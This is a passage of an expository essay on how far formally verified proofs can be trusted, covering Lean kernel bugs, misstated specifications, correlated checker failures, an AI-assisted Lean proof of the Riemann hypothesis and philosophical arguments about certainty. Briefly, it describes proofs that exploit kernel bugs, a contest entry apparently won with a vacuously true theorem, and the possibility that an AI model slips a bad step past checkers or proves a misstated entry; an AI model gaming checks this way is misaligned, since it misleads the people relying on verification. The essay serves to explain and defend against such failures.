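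4. By Gödel's theorem, a theory with enough arithmetic can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

Such a proof would therefore be no comfort.

Carneiro is trying to prove the more modest claim that his checker accepts only proofs that follow Lean's rules. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, which would rule out bugs like those of 2026. Whether the rules are consistent is a separate question. Carneiro earlier showed that Lean 3's rules are consistent if standard set theory is consistent together with axioms saying that certain enormous infinite sets exist. That proof doesn't directly cover the features added in Lean 4, and the set theory it relies on can't prove its own consistency either.

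The bugs in Lean were programming errors, and the developers described the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not the theory. The logic has a much better record than the software. Kang and Kim point out that "the current kernel accepts only valid proofs" is a claim about every possible input, and that nobody has proved it. It resembles the security claim about the login page and rests on the same kind of evidence.

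The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, plans to make checking proofs with other kernels routine. It intends to ship several of these kernels with Lean by February 2027, along with a command that runs them all. This will add less confidence if the kernels share the same errors.

### When the theorem is wrong

A false theorem needs a bug to get past the kernel, but a theorem that is true and says the wrong thing does not. Suppose the bank wants to prove that no customer can overdraw an account. An engineer writes that for every balance $b$ and every withdrawal $w$, both whole numbers,

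$$b - w \ge 0$$

Lean accepts a one-line proof that a balance minus a withdrawal is never negative. In ordinary arithmetic this is false, since £20 minus £50 is −£30. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and their subtraction stops at zero, so 20 − 50 is 0. The theorem is true of Lean's subtraction but doesn't show that an account can't be overdrawn. The proof would still pass all four checks in Lean's guide, and any other correct kernel would accept it too.

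A statement may also be true because its condition never holds. "If a password is both right and wrong, no account leaks" is a theorem whatever the login page does. Somebody may have won a contest this way in July 2026. The security company zkSecurity had invited people to verify a kind of cryptographic program in Lean using as few resources as possible. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a short news item, reports that a rival firm took over the leaderboard and tentatively suggests that it did so by proving "if p then q" with a p that was always false.

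A wrong specification can go unnoticed for years if nobody compares it with the program. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in the formal specification of encryption and decryption in libcrux, a verified library that includes the ML-KEM standard. The error dated from the first version of the file, in August 2024. The verification tool did not detect that the specification and the code disagreed, because the developers had set it to assume the relevant proof without checking it. The project's status page still listed that part as verified. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers at the time, but it identified the file, the setting and the date of the change, all of which outsiders can check.

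Honest users are probably much more likely to encounter a misstated theorem than a soundness bug. Even the careful researchers who translated the *Annals of Mathematics* papers misstated theorems. Google DeepMind asks readers of *Formal Conjectures*, its collection of open problems written in Lean, to report and correct misstated entries. Until someone corrects a misstated entry, an AI model might prove it without solving the problem mathematicians care about.

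Comparator protects against one version of this problem. Lean lets authors change its notation, so a dishonest author could display a famous theorem while giving its symbols other meanings. With comparator, users write the theorem themselves in a separate file that the prover can't alter. If the bank's engineer writes her overdraft theorem there, comparator will confirm that the proof matches it, even though the theorem contains the mistake. She is more likely to notice the mistake by having Lean calculate 20 − 50.

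## When do several checks add up, and when do they fail together?

The Lean FRO's plan to ship several kernels with Lean will help only if the extra kernels reject faulty proofs that the first one accepts. Likewise, testing a program after verifying it, or appointing a second referee for a paper, helps only if the second check catches errors that the first one missed.

### Multiplying odds

Suppose a proof checker accepts every valid proof but also accepts 1 faulty proof in 1,000. By Bayes's rule, its approval multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by 1,000. If a second checker is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, its approval multiplies the odds by another 1,000. A proof that started at even odds has odds of a million to one after both checkers approve it.

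For any two pieces of evidence, $E_1$ and $E_2$, the full rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H,E_1)}$$

The denominator of the last fraction is the chance that the second checker accepts a faulty proof that the first has already accepted. If the checkers are independent, this chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as for any other faulty proof. If the second checker is a copy of the first, this chance is 1, so the fraction is also 1 and the second approval adds no evidence.

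Most pairs of checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a faulty proof exploits a *common cause*, a single flaw that makes every checker accept the proof. The table shows how often all the checkers accept a faulty proof.

| Number of checkers | Independent mistakes only | With the common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,901 |
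| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

The common cause accounts for 99 percent of the errors that two checkers make together, so adding a third checker with the same flaw removes almost none of them. Halving the chance of the common cause would help far more, reducing the chance that both checkers err to about 1 in 19,600.

Two checks can fail together because they use the same library, or because their authors learned the same wrong rule from a textbook. A misstated theorem, like the engineer's about overdrafts, is the most extreme case, because every correct kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

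### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Checkers can also fail together without sharing any code. In the 1970s engineers began to propose that several teams write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions and take a majority vote. Reliability estimates for this approach often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27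 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with a reference program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than independent programs would have. The first row of the table below gives the main result, and the other two rows follow from the counts Knight and Leveson published.

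| Per million inputs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which at least two of the 27 failed | About 130 | 1,255 |
| Inputs on which both programs in an average pair failed | 0.4 | 13 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs in an average trio failed | 1 | 37 |

On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. Taking a vote among three programs made failure 19 times less likely, but it would have made failure more than 600 times less likely if the programs had failed independently. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of more than 30.

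Several students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles when the specification required programs to compare the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but can differ when a computer rounds its results. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later examined the faults and found that quite different mistakes, in different parts of the programs, could also cause failures on the same unusual inputs.

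Supporters of the voting method objected that the students had not followed its full procedure, which includes strict rules for keeping teams apart and resolving unclear specifications. The exact ratios may well differ for professional teams. But the experiment tested whether having different people write the programs is enough to justify multiplying their failure rates, and it was not enough for these 27 programs.

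### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never speak to one another tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on input $x$. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of $\theta$. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. The chance that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of $\theta^2$, which statisticians can split into two parts:

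$$E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first part is the value expected under independence. The second, the *variance*, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on any one of them. No program ever fails on the rest. A program then fails on 1 random input in 1,000, like the checkers in the first example. Two programs fail together when the input is hard and both get it wrong, which has a probability of

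$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The joint error is a hundred times higher than independence predicts, although the programs have no component in common. A third program reduces it to 1 in 100,000. The third program helps more here than it did with a single shared flaw, where it was almost useless, but each extra program cuts the error by a factor of only 10, compared with 1,000 under independence.

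An attacker gains even more from hard inputs because he doesn't have to choose at random. If he knows which ones are hard and tries only those, each has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating both programs. If the chances are independent, he has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that different methods produce. If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the failure chances for the two methods, the probability that both programs fail is

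$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The last term, the *covariance*, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but it can also be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are always easy for method B, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Someone choosing a second check should therefore look for one that is strong where the first is weak, even if it is less accurate overall. For example, random testing easily finds a fault that affects many inputs but will almost always miss one that only a single password triggers. A proof covers both faults if its specification is right.

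### When good news lowers confidence

Engineers often support a safety claim with two separate arguments, or *legs*, such as a long test without failures and a formal verification. They hope that one leg will still support the claim if the other turns out to be unsound. Littlewood and David Wright analysed this practice in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007). Their probability model of a simplified safety system included doubts about the specification and about the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether a test answer is right.

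In an example that Littlewood and Wright considered reasonably plausible, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than reasonably strong independent legs would give. They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second leg left an assessor less confident than the first leg alone.

By Bayes's rule, a favourable result from the second leg of an argument lowers confidence in the claim if, given what the first leg has shown, that result is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true.

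Suppose the bank has a new program for calculating interest. It is acceptable if it makes no more than a few small rounding errors in a million accounts. After verification, the engineer is 95 percent sure that it is acceptable (odds of 19 to 1). Her remaining doubt is that the whole team may have misread the rules for leap years. In that case the specification is wrong, the proof is about the wrong calculation, and the oracle, a second program the same team wrote, contains the same mistake.

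She now compares the two programs on a million accounts, and they agree on every one. An acceptable program would usually have differed from the oracle in a few roundings, so suppose it had only a 5 percent chance of perfect agreement. If the team misread the rules, it probably also copied the interest calculation from one program to the other, and perfect agreement was certain. The odds become

$$19 \times \frac{0.05}{1} = 0.95$$

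Her confidence has fallen from 95 to about 49 percent after a test in which nothing went wrong.

These numbers were invented to produce the effect, and Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether it happens when experts judge real systems. A milder version of the claim is easier to believe. Whenever a result could come from a broken test, an assessor should ask how often a working test would produce it. The engineer could plant errors in the interest program and see whether the oracle detects them. She would also need somebody outside the team to read the leap-year rules, because an oracle that detects planted errors may still be based on the team's misunderstanding of those rules.

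### Does an attacker need the same bug twice?

In March 2026 Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued that getting a false proof past several independent kernels would require finding the same bug in each. Hindustan Times gives a similar reason for trusting cross-checks: a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture four months later got past Lean's kernel and the separate checker nanoda by using two different bugs. An attacker needs one file that every checker accepts, but the checkers can accept it for different reasons.

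Most pairs of bugs would be hard to combine in this way, because when a trick fools one checker, the other usually rejects it. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine, because the part of the file that Lean's kernel left unchecked could hold an expression that fooled nanoda. Lean's (2026) notes on the fix warn that this kind of bug can be combined with unrelated bugs in other checkers.

Lean's developers replied, in an account excerpted by skybrian, that checking with an independent kernel "still works", since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two implementations. On the day Kumar published his file, the latest version of nanoda rejected the proof, although the latest version of Lean's own kernel accepted it. The developers conclude that users need up-to-date versions of both. An old checker adds little protection because an attacker may be able to look up its bugs.

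This reply is fair, but one of the bugs fixed in August is a harder test of de Moura's argument. Nanoda and the official kernel both wrongly treated unclear cases as "not a proof", so the same false proof passed both checkers. De Moura had considered such a shared bug unlikely. Different people had written the two checkers in different programming languages, yet they went wrong at the same difficult point, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict.

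The table compares Lean's official kernel with two other checkers on four of the summer's bugs in the kernel. Its sources are the developers' account of the Collatz case and the August release notes from Lean (2026).

| Bug in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (the Collatz case) | Did not share it, but an old version had another bug that the same file used | Shared it |
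| Unclear cases treated as "not a proof" | Shared it | Probably did not share it |
| Expressions grouped as equal without a direct comparison | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Overflow in the counter that tracks memory use | Not affected | Exposed to the same runtime, because it is written in Lean |

A current copy of nanoda would have stopped three of these four. Four bugs are far too few to estimate a rate, and people were mostly searching the official kernel, so the table leaves out any bugs that only nanoda has. But if nanoda typically missed one in four, its approval would multiply the odds by only about 4 when someone is trying to exploit the official kernel. The figure of 1,000 in the first example might be closer for honest mistakes, which would have to trigger bugs in both checkers by accident.

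The table also suggests choosing an extra checker whose bugs differ from those of the checkers already in use. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug but apparently lacks the one that nanoda shares. Each checker therefore covers a gap in the other, and using both would have been a better defence than using two copies of either.

### Checking the Riemann proof

The most thorough use of several checkers so far was in November 2026, on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the *zeta function*, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians use this function to study how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. It had 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

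A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their announcement at length. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and published a log of the results.

Eight days before the proof appeared, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard wrote down four things to check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them as whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the joint statement covered the same four points. Each check addresses a different way the proof could fail, so passing one can't make up for failing another.

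#### The statement

The zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis were already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that added them, which also proved a classical theorem about prime numbers from the same definitions. Alpöge used this existing version of the hypothesis, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit his proof.

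Two separate comparison tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to Mathlib's, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out the trick of displaying a famous theorem while giving its symbols other meanings, but it would not reveal a mistake in Mathlib's own definition. To look for such a mistake, Sutherland checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis, HeadTopics reports. A wrong definition would probably have made some of these derivations fail, unless the equivalent statements contained a matching mistake.

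These checks addressed a doubt that extra kernels could not. Before the joint statement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He called Lean a robust checker but warned that people must make sure it is proving what they want it to prove. Maynard did not say how much of his doubt concerned the statement being proved, but if it was half of a 2 percent doubt, more kernels could not have raised his confidence above 99 percent, while reading the definitions might have.

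#### Assumptions and builds

An author can make a proof trivial by assuming its conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland's log shows that the five main theorems, which include a generalized form of the hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Compiling the library produces an *export*, a file that lists every definition and proof step in a form other checkers can read. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports that dozens of people around the world built the library and got the same export of 61,570,595,788 bytes. Sutherland's team also rebuilt it on a machine with no network connection, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the result was identical byte for byte.

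These builds make it very unlikely that a damaged download, a memory error or tampering on one computer affected the result. They provide almost no evidence about bugs in Lean, because everyone ran the same software. If the proof triggered a bug in Lean's kernel, the kernel would have accepted the proof in all of the dozens of builds, so they count as only one check against such a bug.

#### The isolated export

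A malicious metaprogram in the library could interfere with the kernel while Lean compiles the library. The communities therefore checked the export, which Mint describes as inert because it contains no code to run. According to Lean, Comparator also checks an exported proof, outside the sandbox.

Isolation stops hidden programs but not hidden proof steps. According to Lean's release notes, some of the summer's bugs survive in an export, and users need an external checker such as nanoda to guard against them.

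All the external checkers read the same export. A shared input like this is dangerous only if an error in it can make a bad proof look good, which here means an error in the statement being proved. If the exporting program had garbled the library, the result would almost certainly have been nonsense that every checker rejected. If the export contains a valid proof of the right statement, the hypothesis is proved, however the file was produced. The people running the checkers must therefore check that the statement in the export itself is the right one.

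#### The kernels

Lean's official kernel accepted all 175,187 modules one at a time. Two more checks with the official kernel were still running when ENTER.CO reported on Sutherland's log. Nanoda accepted the complete export in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, did so in a little over three minutes. HeadTopics reports that Lean4Lean also accepted every module, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. The checker had reached the limit before it finished checking those five, so it had not rejected them.

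The kernels differ in how much they add. For a proof found with AI, the summer's bugs indicate the risk better than the record of honest mathematicians does. Judged by those bugs, nanoda and Lean4Lean are each a useful but not independent check.

According to Mint, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, both have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. (ENTER.CO attributes such a proof to nanoda instead of con-ron.) A tested checker's success shows that nobody has found a bug that would let this proof through. A correctness proof also covers bugs that nobody has thought to look for, including bugs at the difficult points where separate programmers all tend to make mistakes.

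The correctness proofs depend on the proof checker that accepted them, and the verified programs still run on ordinary compilers and processors. Mint adds that these proofs address possible flaws in Lean's underlying logic. Because of Gödel's theorem, a proof that covers all of that logic must rely on stronger assumptions, which a doubter would have to trust.

The next table sets out which risk each check removes and what could defeat it.

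| Risk | Check | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib's earlier definition, two comparison tools, equivalent statements | A mistake in the definitions that every reader missed |
| The proof assumes its conclusion | List of axioms | A false standard axiom |
| One computer or download was faulty | Dozens of identical builds | A bug in the software that all the builders used |
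| A hidden program interferes with the kernel | Isolated export | Proof steps that exploit the kernel without running any code |
| The kernel has a bug | Several kernels, two with correctness proofs | Bugs in all of them that this one proof triggers, plus an error in the correctness proofs or the software beneath them |
| Lean's rules are contradictory | Proofs about the rules | A contradiction in the assumptions behind those proofs |

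Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs. This leaves out the first and last rows of the table, which concern the statement and the logic. It also makes the fifth row sound more likely than it is. Several of the checkers probably do have unnoticed bugs, since developers found so many in 2026, but a wrong proof would have to trigger a bug that lets it pass in every checker, including the two with correctness proofs.

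A forger would not need 17 million lines to do this, because the Riemann hypothesis would follow from Gopinathan's short proof of False in a few more steps. The length of Alpöge's proof counts slightly against deliberate fraud, but it does not rule out a single bad step in a long, otherwise genuine argument. An AI model might have found such a step while trying to get past an obstacle. The extra kernels are most useful against that possibility. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance that something is amiss at "approximately zero".

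#### A proof that shares almost nothing

All these checks examine the same proof, and most of them depend on Lean's logic and Mathlib's definitions. A second proof by another method would have much less in common with them. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages, the product of almost 12 years' work without AI. According to the report that Off the Kuff reproduces, Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, said the draft takes a completely different approach and that he considered it credible, with no major gaps.

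Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft, and Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If it holds up, it will support the hypothesis even for someone who distrusts Lean, Mathlib and Claude, because an error in any of them could not have caused an error in Masullo's pages. Likewise, a mistake that Masullo and his readers overlooked would not affect whether a kernel accepts 17 million lines of Lean. But even if the draft holds up, it will provide no evidence that each step of Alpöge's proof is valid.

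## Is it ever right to be completely certain?

James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain of the Riemann proof before most of the checks were finished. Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of them, put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". More checks could lower that estimate, but it is less clear that anyone could ever be justified in putting it at exactly zero.

### A belief that evidence cannot change

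The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that people should almost never be completely certain. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a University of Cambridge programme on risk, gives his rule that people should assign a probability of 1 only to what logic can show to be true, and 0 only to what logic can show to be false. Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

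The reason for the rule lies in Bayes's theorem, which for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$ can take this form:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

If $P(H)$ is 1, then $P(\neg H)$ is 0 and the last term vanishes. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so the answer is 1 whatever the evidence. The only exception is evidence that would be impossible if $H$ were true, such as a working exploit against a page that, under $H$, has none. The formula then gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

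Suppose three testers, working independently, each tell the bank's security officer that they have found an exploit in the login page. Each report is 1,000 times as likely if the page has an exploit as if it doesn't. The table shows how confident she should be that the page is secure.

| Starting confidence | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
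| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who starts with a doubt of one in a million can ignore the first report but not all three. With no doubt at all, they would have to conclude that all the testers were wrong, even if there were three hundred. Lindley's own example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He advised giving it a probability of perhaps one in a million, because otherwise even astronauts returning with samples could not change your mind.

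His exception for logic seems to cover every correct proof. David Hume had argued against any such exception more than two centuries earlier.

### Infallible rules and fallible people

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), accepted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but argued that people make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who finishes a proof should therefore ask how often their reasoning has gone wrong before, and the answer gives them only a probability that the proof is correct. Hume thought mathematicians grow more confident in a new result each time they go over the proof, more confident still when their friends approve, and most confident when the whole learned world agrees. Merchants, he added, lay out their accounts in a way that makes them more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would.

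Hume argues that short calculations, like long ones, are never completely certain. Nobody thinks the total of a long column of figures is certain. If we shorten the column one number at a time, until only two single numbers are left to add, there is no step at which probability turns into certainty. And if each small addition were certain, the long total would be certain too, because it is made up entirely of small additions.

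This last step is not quite right, because a clerk can get every addition correct and still lose his place or miscopy a digit. But even someone adding 2 and 2 has to read the figures and remember the question, so they run the same risk, though a much smaller one.

### A million statements and one mistake

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, proposes a way to judge how small the risk of being wrong can be. Being 99.99 percent sure of something implies that you could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might manage this with statements as simple as "2 + 2 = 4", but not with statements like "53 is a prime number". For 99.9999 percent, they would need a million statements, which would take almost a year to make at one every 20 seconds, 16 hours a day.

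For 99.9999999999 percent, they would need a trillion. Yudkowsky says this would take a hundred human lifetimes, but at the same speed it would take about 950,000 years, or more than 10,000 lifetimes, which rather strengthens his argument.

He accepts that 2 + 2 is exactly 4, but thinks a person who believes it might be misremembering or hallucinating the evidence.

The example of 53 is open to dispute. Dividing 53 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every non-prime number from 4 to 120 is a multiple of at least one of those four. Someone who has checked this several times has better grounds for believing that 53 is prime than for believing most of the statements they would come up with in a series of 10,000, especially as Yudkowsky wants a different kind of statement each time. A 2013 reply to him is titled *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53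 Is Prime*.

The test is more persuasive as an argument against assigning a probability of exactly 1. By the rule of three, even a million statements without a mistake would show only that the speaker's error rate is probably below 3 in a million, and no finite record could show that it is zero.

One reader of the essay proposed a harder case, the law that a statement and its denial are never both true. Probability theory depends on this law, so the reader questioned whether a probability could express doubt about it. That seems correct for calculations, which have to assume the law. But it doesn't follow that people can be certain whenever they believe they have applied the law correctly.

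### When the argument itself may be wrong

Experts often state probabilities that no record could support. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Write $C$ for the catastrophe and $S$ for "the argument is sound". The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and the total risk is the sum of the two:

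$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\neg S)\,P(C \mid \neg S)$$

Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. Then

$$P(C) = 0.999 \times 0.000000001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00001$$

The risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so refining the calculation until the stated risk was one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

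A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model fits the situation, and whether the calculations are correct. A calculation error lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If an assessor is 99.9 percent sure of the theory, 99 percent sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9 percent sure of the calculations, she should be only 98.8 percent sure of the argument.

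Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Nobody can be that sure of the physics behind this figure, so the total risk depends almost entirely on how dangerous the machine would be if the physics were wrong. Cosmic rays provide separate evidence of safety, because they have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it.

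Separate arguments can greatly reduce the second term. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 100 if both are flawed, then the possibility that both are flawed adds only 1 in 100 million to the total risk. As with proof checkers, this calculation would be wrong if the arguments shared a mistake.

The formula also applies to a proof that a system is secure. Earlier, an engineer was about 94 percent sure that her specification and proof were both right, which put her confidence in the system at 94 percent or more. If she thinks a system like hers would have an even chance of being secure without a valid proof, her confidence should be

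$$0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.5 = 0.97$$

If a security proof is sound and fits the system, it rules out an exploit. An engineer relying on the proof should still give an exploit a 3 percent chance, because the proof may contain a mistake or may not match the system.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra doubt can lower an estimate as easily as raise it. But when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt about an argument for near-certainty lowers confidence.

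### Can doubt consume itself?

Ord and colleagues add in a note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed. Hume had already described this regress. He wrote that after correcting a belief for our fallibility, we must allow for error in our estimate of that fallibility, then for error in that allowance, and so on forever. He concluded that each correction weakens the original belief until nothing remains of it.

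If every correction removed 1 percent of what was left, a belief would indeed drain away. After 100 corrections 37 percent would remain, and after 1,000 only 0.004 percent. But suppose the corrections shrink, so that the first removes 10 percent, the next 1 percent, the next 0.1 percent, and so on:

$$0.9 \times 0.99 \times 0.999 \times 0.9999 \times \cdots \approx 0.89$$

The first correction lowers the belief to 90 percent, and the infinitely many that follow lower it by about one more percentage point in total. Hume thought that reducing any finite quantity infinitely many times must leave nothing, which is mathematically false. But he could still ask why the corrections should shrink, since the mind is no more reliable when it makes the thousandth than when it made the first.

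A better reply is that doubting one's own reliability doesn't have to lower one's confidence. Suppose a mathematician thinks she gets 90 percent of her proofs right, then reflects that the true figure might equally well be 85 or 95 percent. The average is still 90 percent, so her confidence in her latest proof should stay the same. If she learns that she has underestimated her reliability, it should rise.

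An estimate close to 100 percent can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Suppose someone believes she is 99.99 percent reliable but allows a 1 in 100 chance that the true figure is only 90 percent. Her confidence falls to 99.89 percent. If she then decides that the 1 in 100 chance is equally likely to be 0 or 2 in 100, her confidence stays at 99.89 percent, because those two values average to 1 in 100.

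The regress also shouldn't end at zero. Giving a theorem a probability of 0 means being certain that it is false, and someone who has lost all trust in her own reasoning has no grounds for that certainty either. She should go back to whatever she would have believed without the proof. Hume's other phrase for the result, a "total suspense of judgment", describes this better.

Hume never accepted the sceptical conclusion. He wrote that nature makes us judge as surely as it makes us breathe, and that nobody has ever sincerely held that everything is uncertain. His explanation was that by the third or fourth round of self-examination the mind is straining, and strained thoughts have little effect on what we believe. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.

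Hume also rejected the quick answer that a sceptic who reasons against reason refutes himself. He thought the sceptic's argument depends on reason for its authority, so it weakens only as fast as reason does and the two would vanish together. But if endless corrections can add up to only a small loss of confidence, belief can survive them without help from nature. His original point about human fallibility still holds, and it is enough to rule out complete certainty about a proof that somebody has just read.

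### Why probability theory demands certainty about logic

The arguments against certainty all rely on probability theory, which in its standard form requires complete certainty about logic. One of its axioms assigns probability 1 to whatever holds in every possible case, such as "either the page has an exploit or it doesn't". The axioms also imply that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Someone who is certain of the basic assumptions of mathematics must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof. By this standard, Bernhard Riemann should have been certain of his hypothesis in 1859, and Maynard's remaining 1 or 2 percent of doubt was irrational.

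Philosophers call this ideal *logical omniscience*. The usual argument for it concerns bets. Suppose Maynard is 98 percent sure of the hypothesis and sells a ticket for 99 pence that pays £1 if it is true. Because the hypothesis is necessarily true, he is certain to lose a penny. The argument assumes that a rational person never accepts a bet that is certain to lose.

But Maynard would have had to work through the proof to see that the loss was certain. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic theory, in which a person's probabilities have to be consistent only with what they have worked out. Someone may know that A is true and that A implies B, and still be unsure of B because they have never put the two together.

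Daniel Garber developed a related idea in 1983 to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity accounts for the difference, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour. Einstein had learned that his theory implied a long-known fact. A logically omniscient physicist would have known of that implication from the start.

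Garber treats "the theory implies the fact" as a statement that can have a probability of its own. Suppose a physicist is 20 percent sure of a theory. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it implies the known shift if it is right, and a 10 percent chance if it is wrong. When she learns that it does imply the shift, the odds in its favor rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and her confidence rises to 69 percent. A mathematician can treat "this manuscript proves the theorem" in the same way, as in the earlier calculation about referees. Garber's reasoner still has to be perfect at the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not".

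### A market in theorems

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and improves these probabilities as it calculates. A longer MIRI paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), gives the algorithm.

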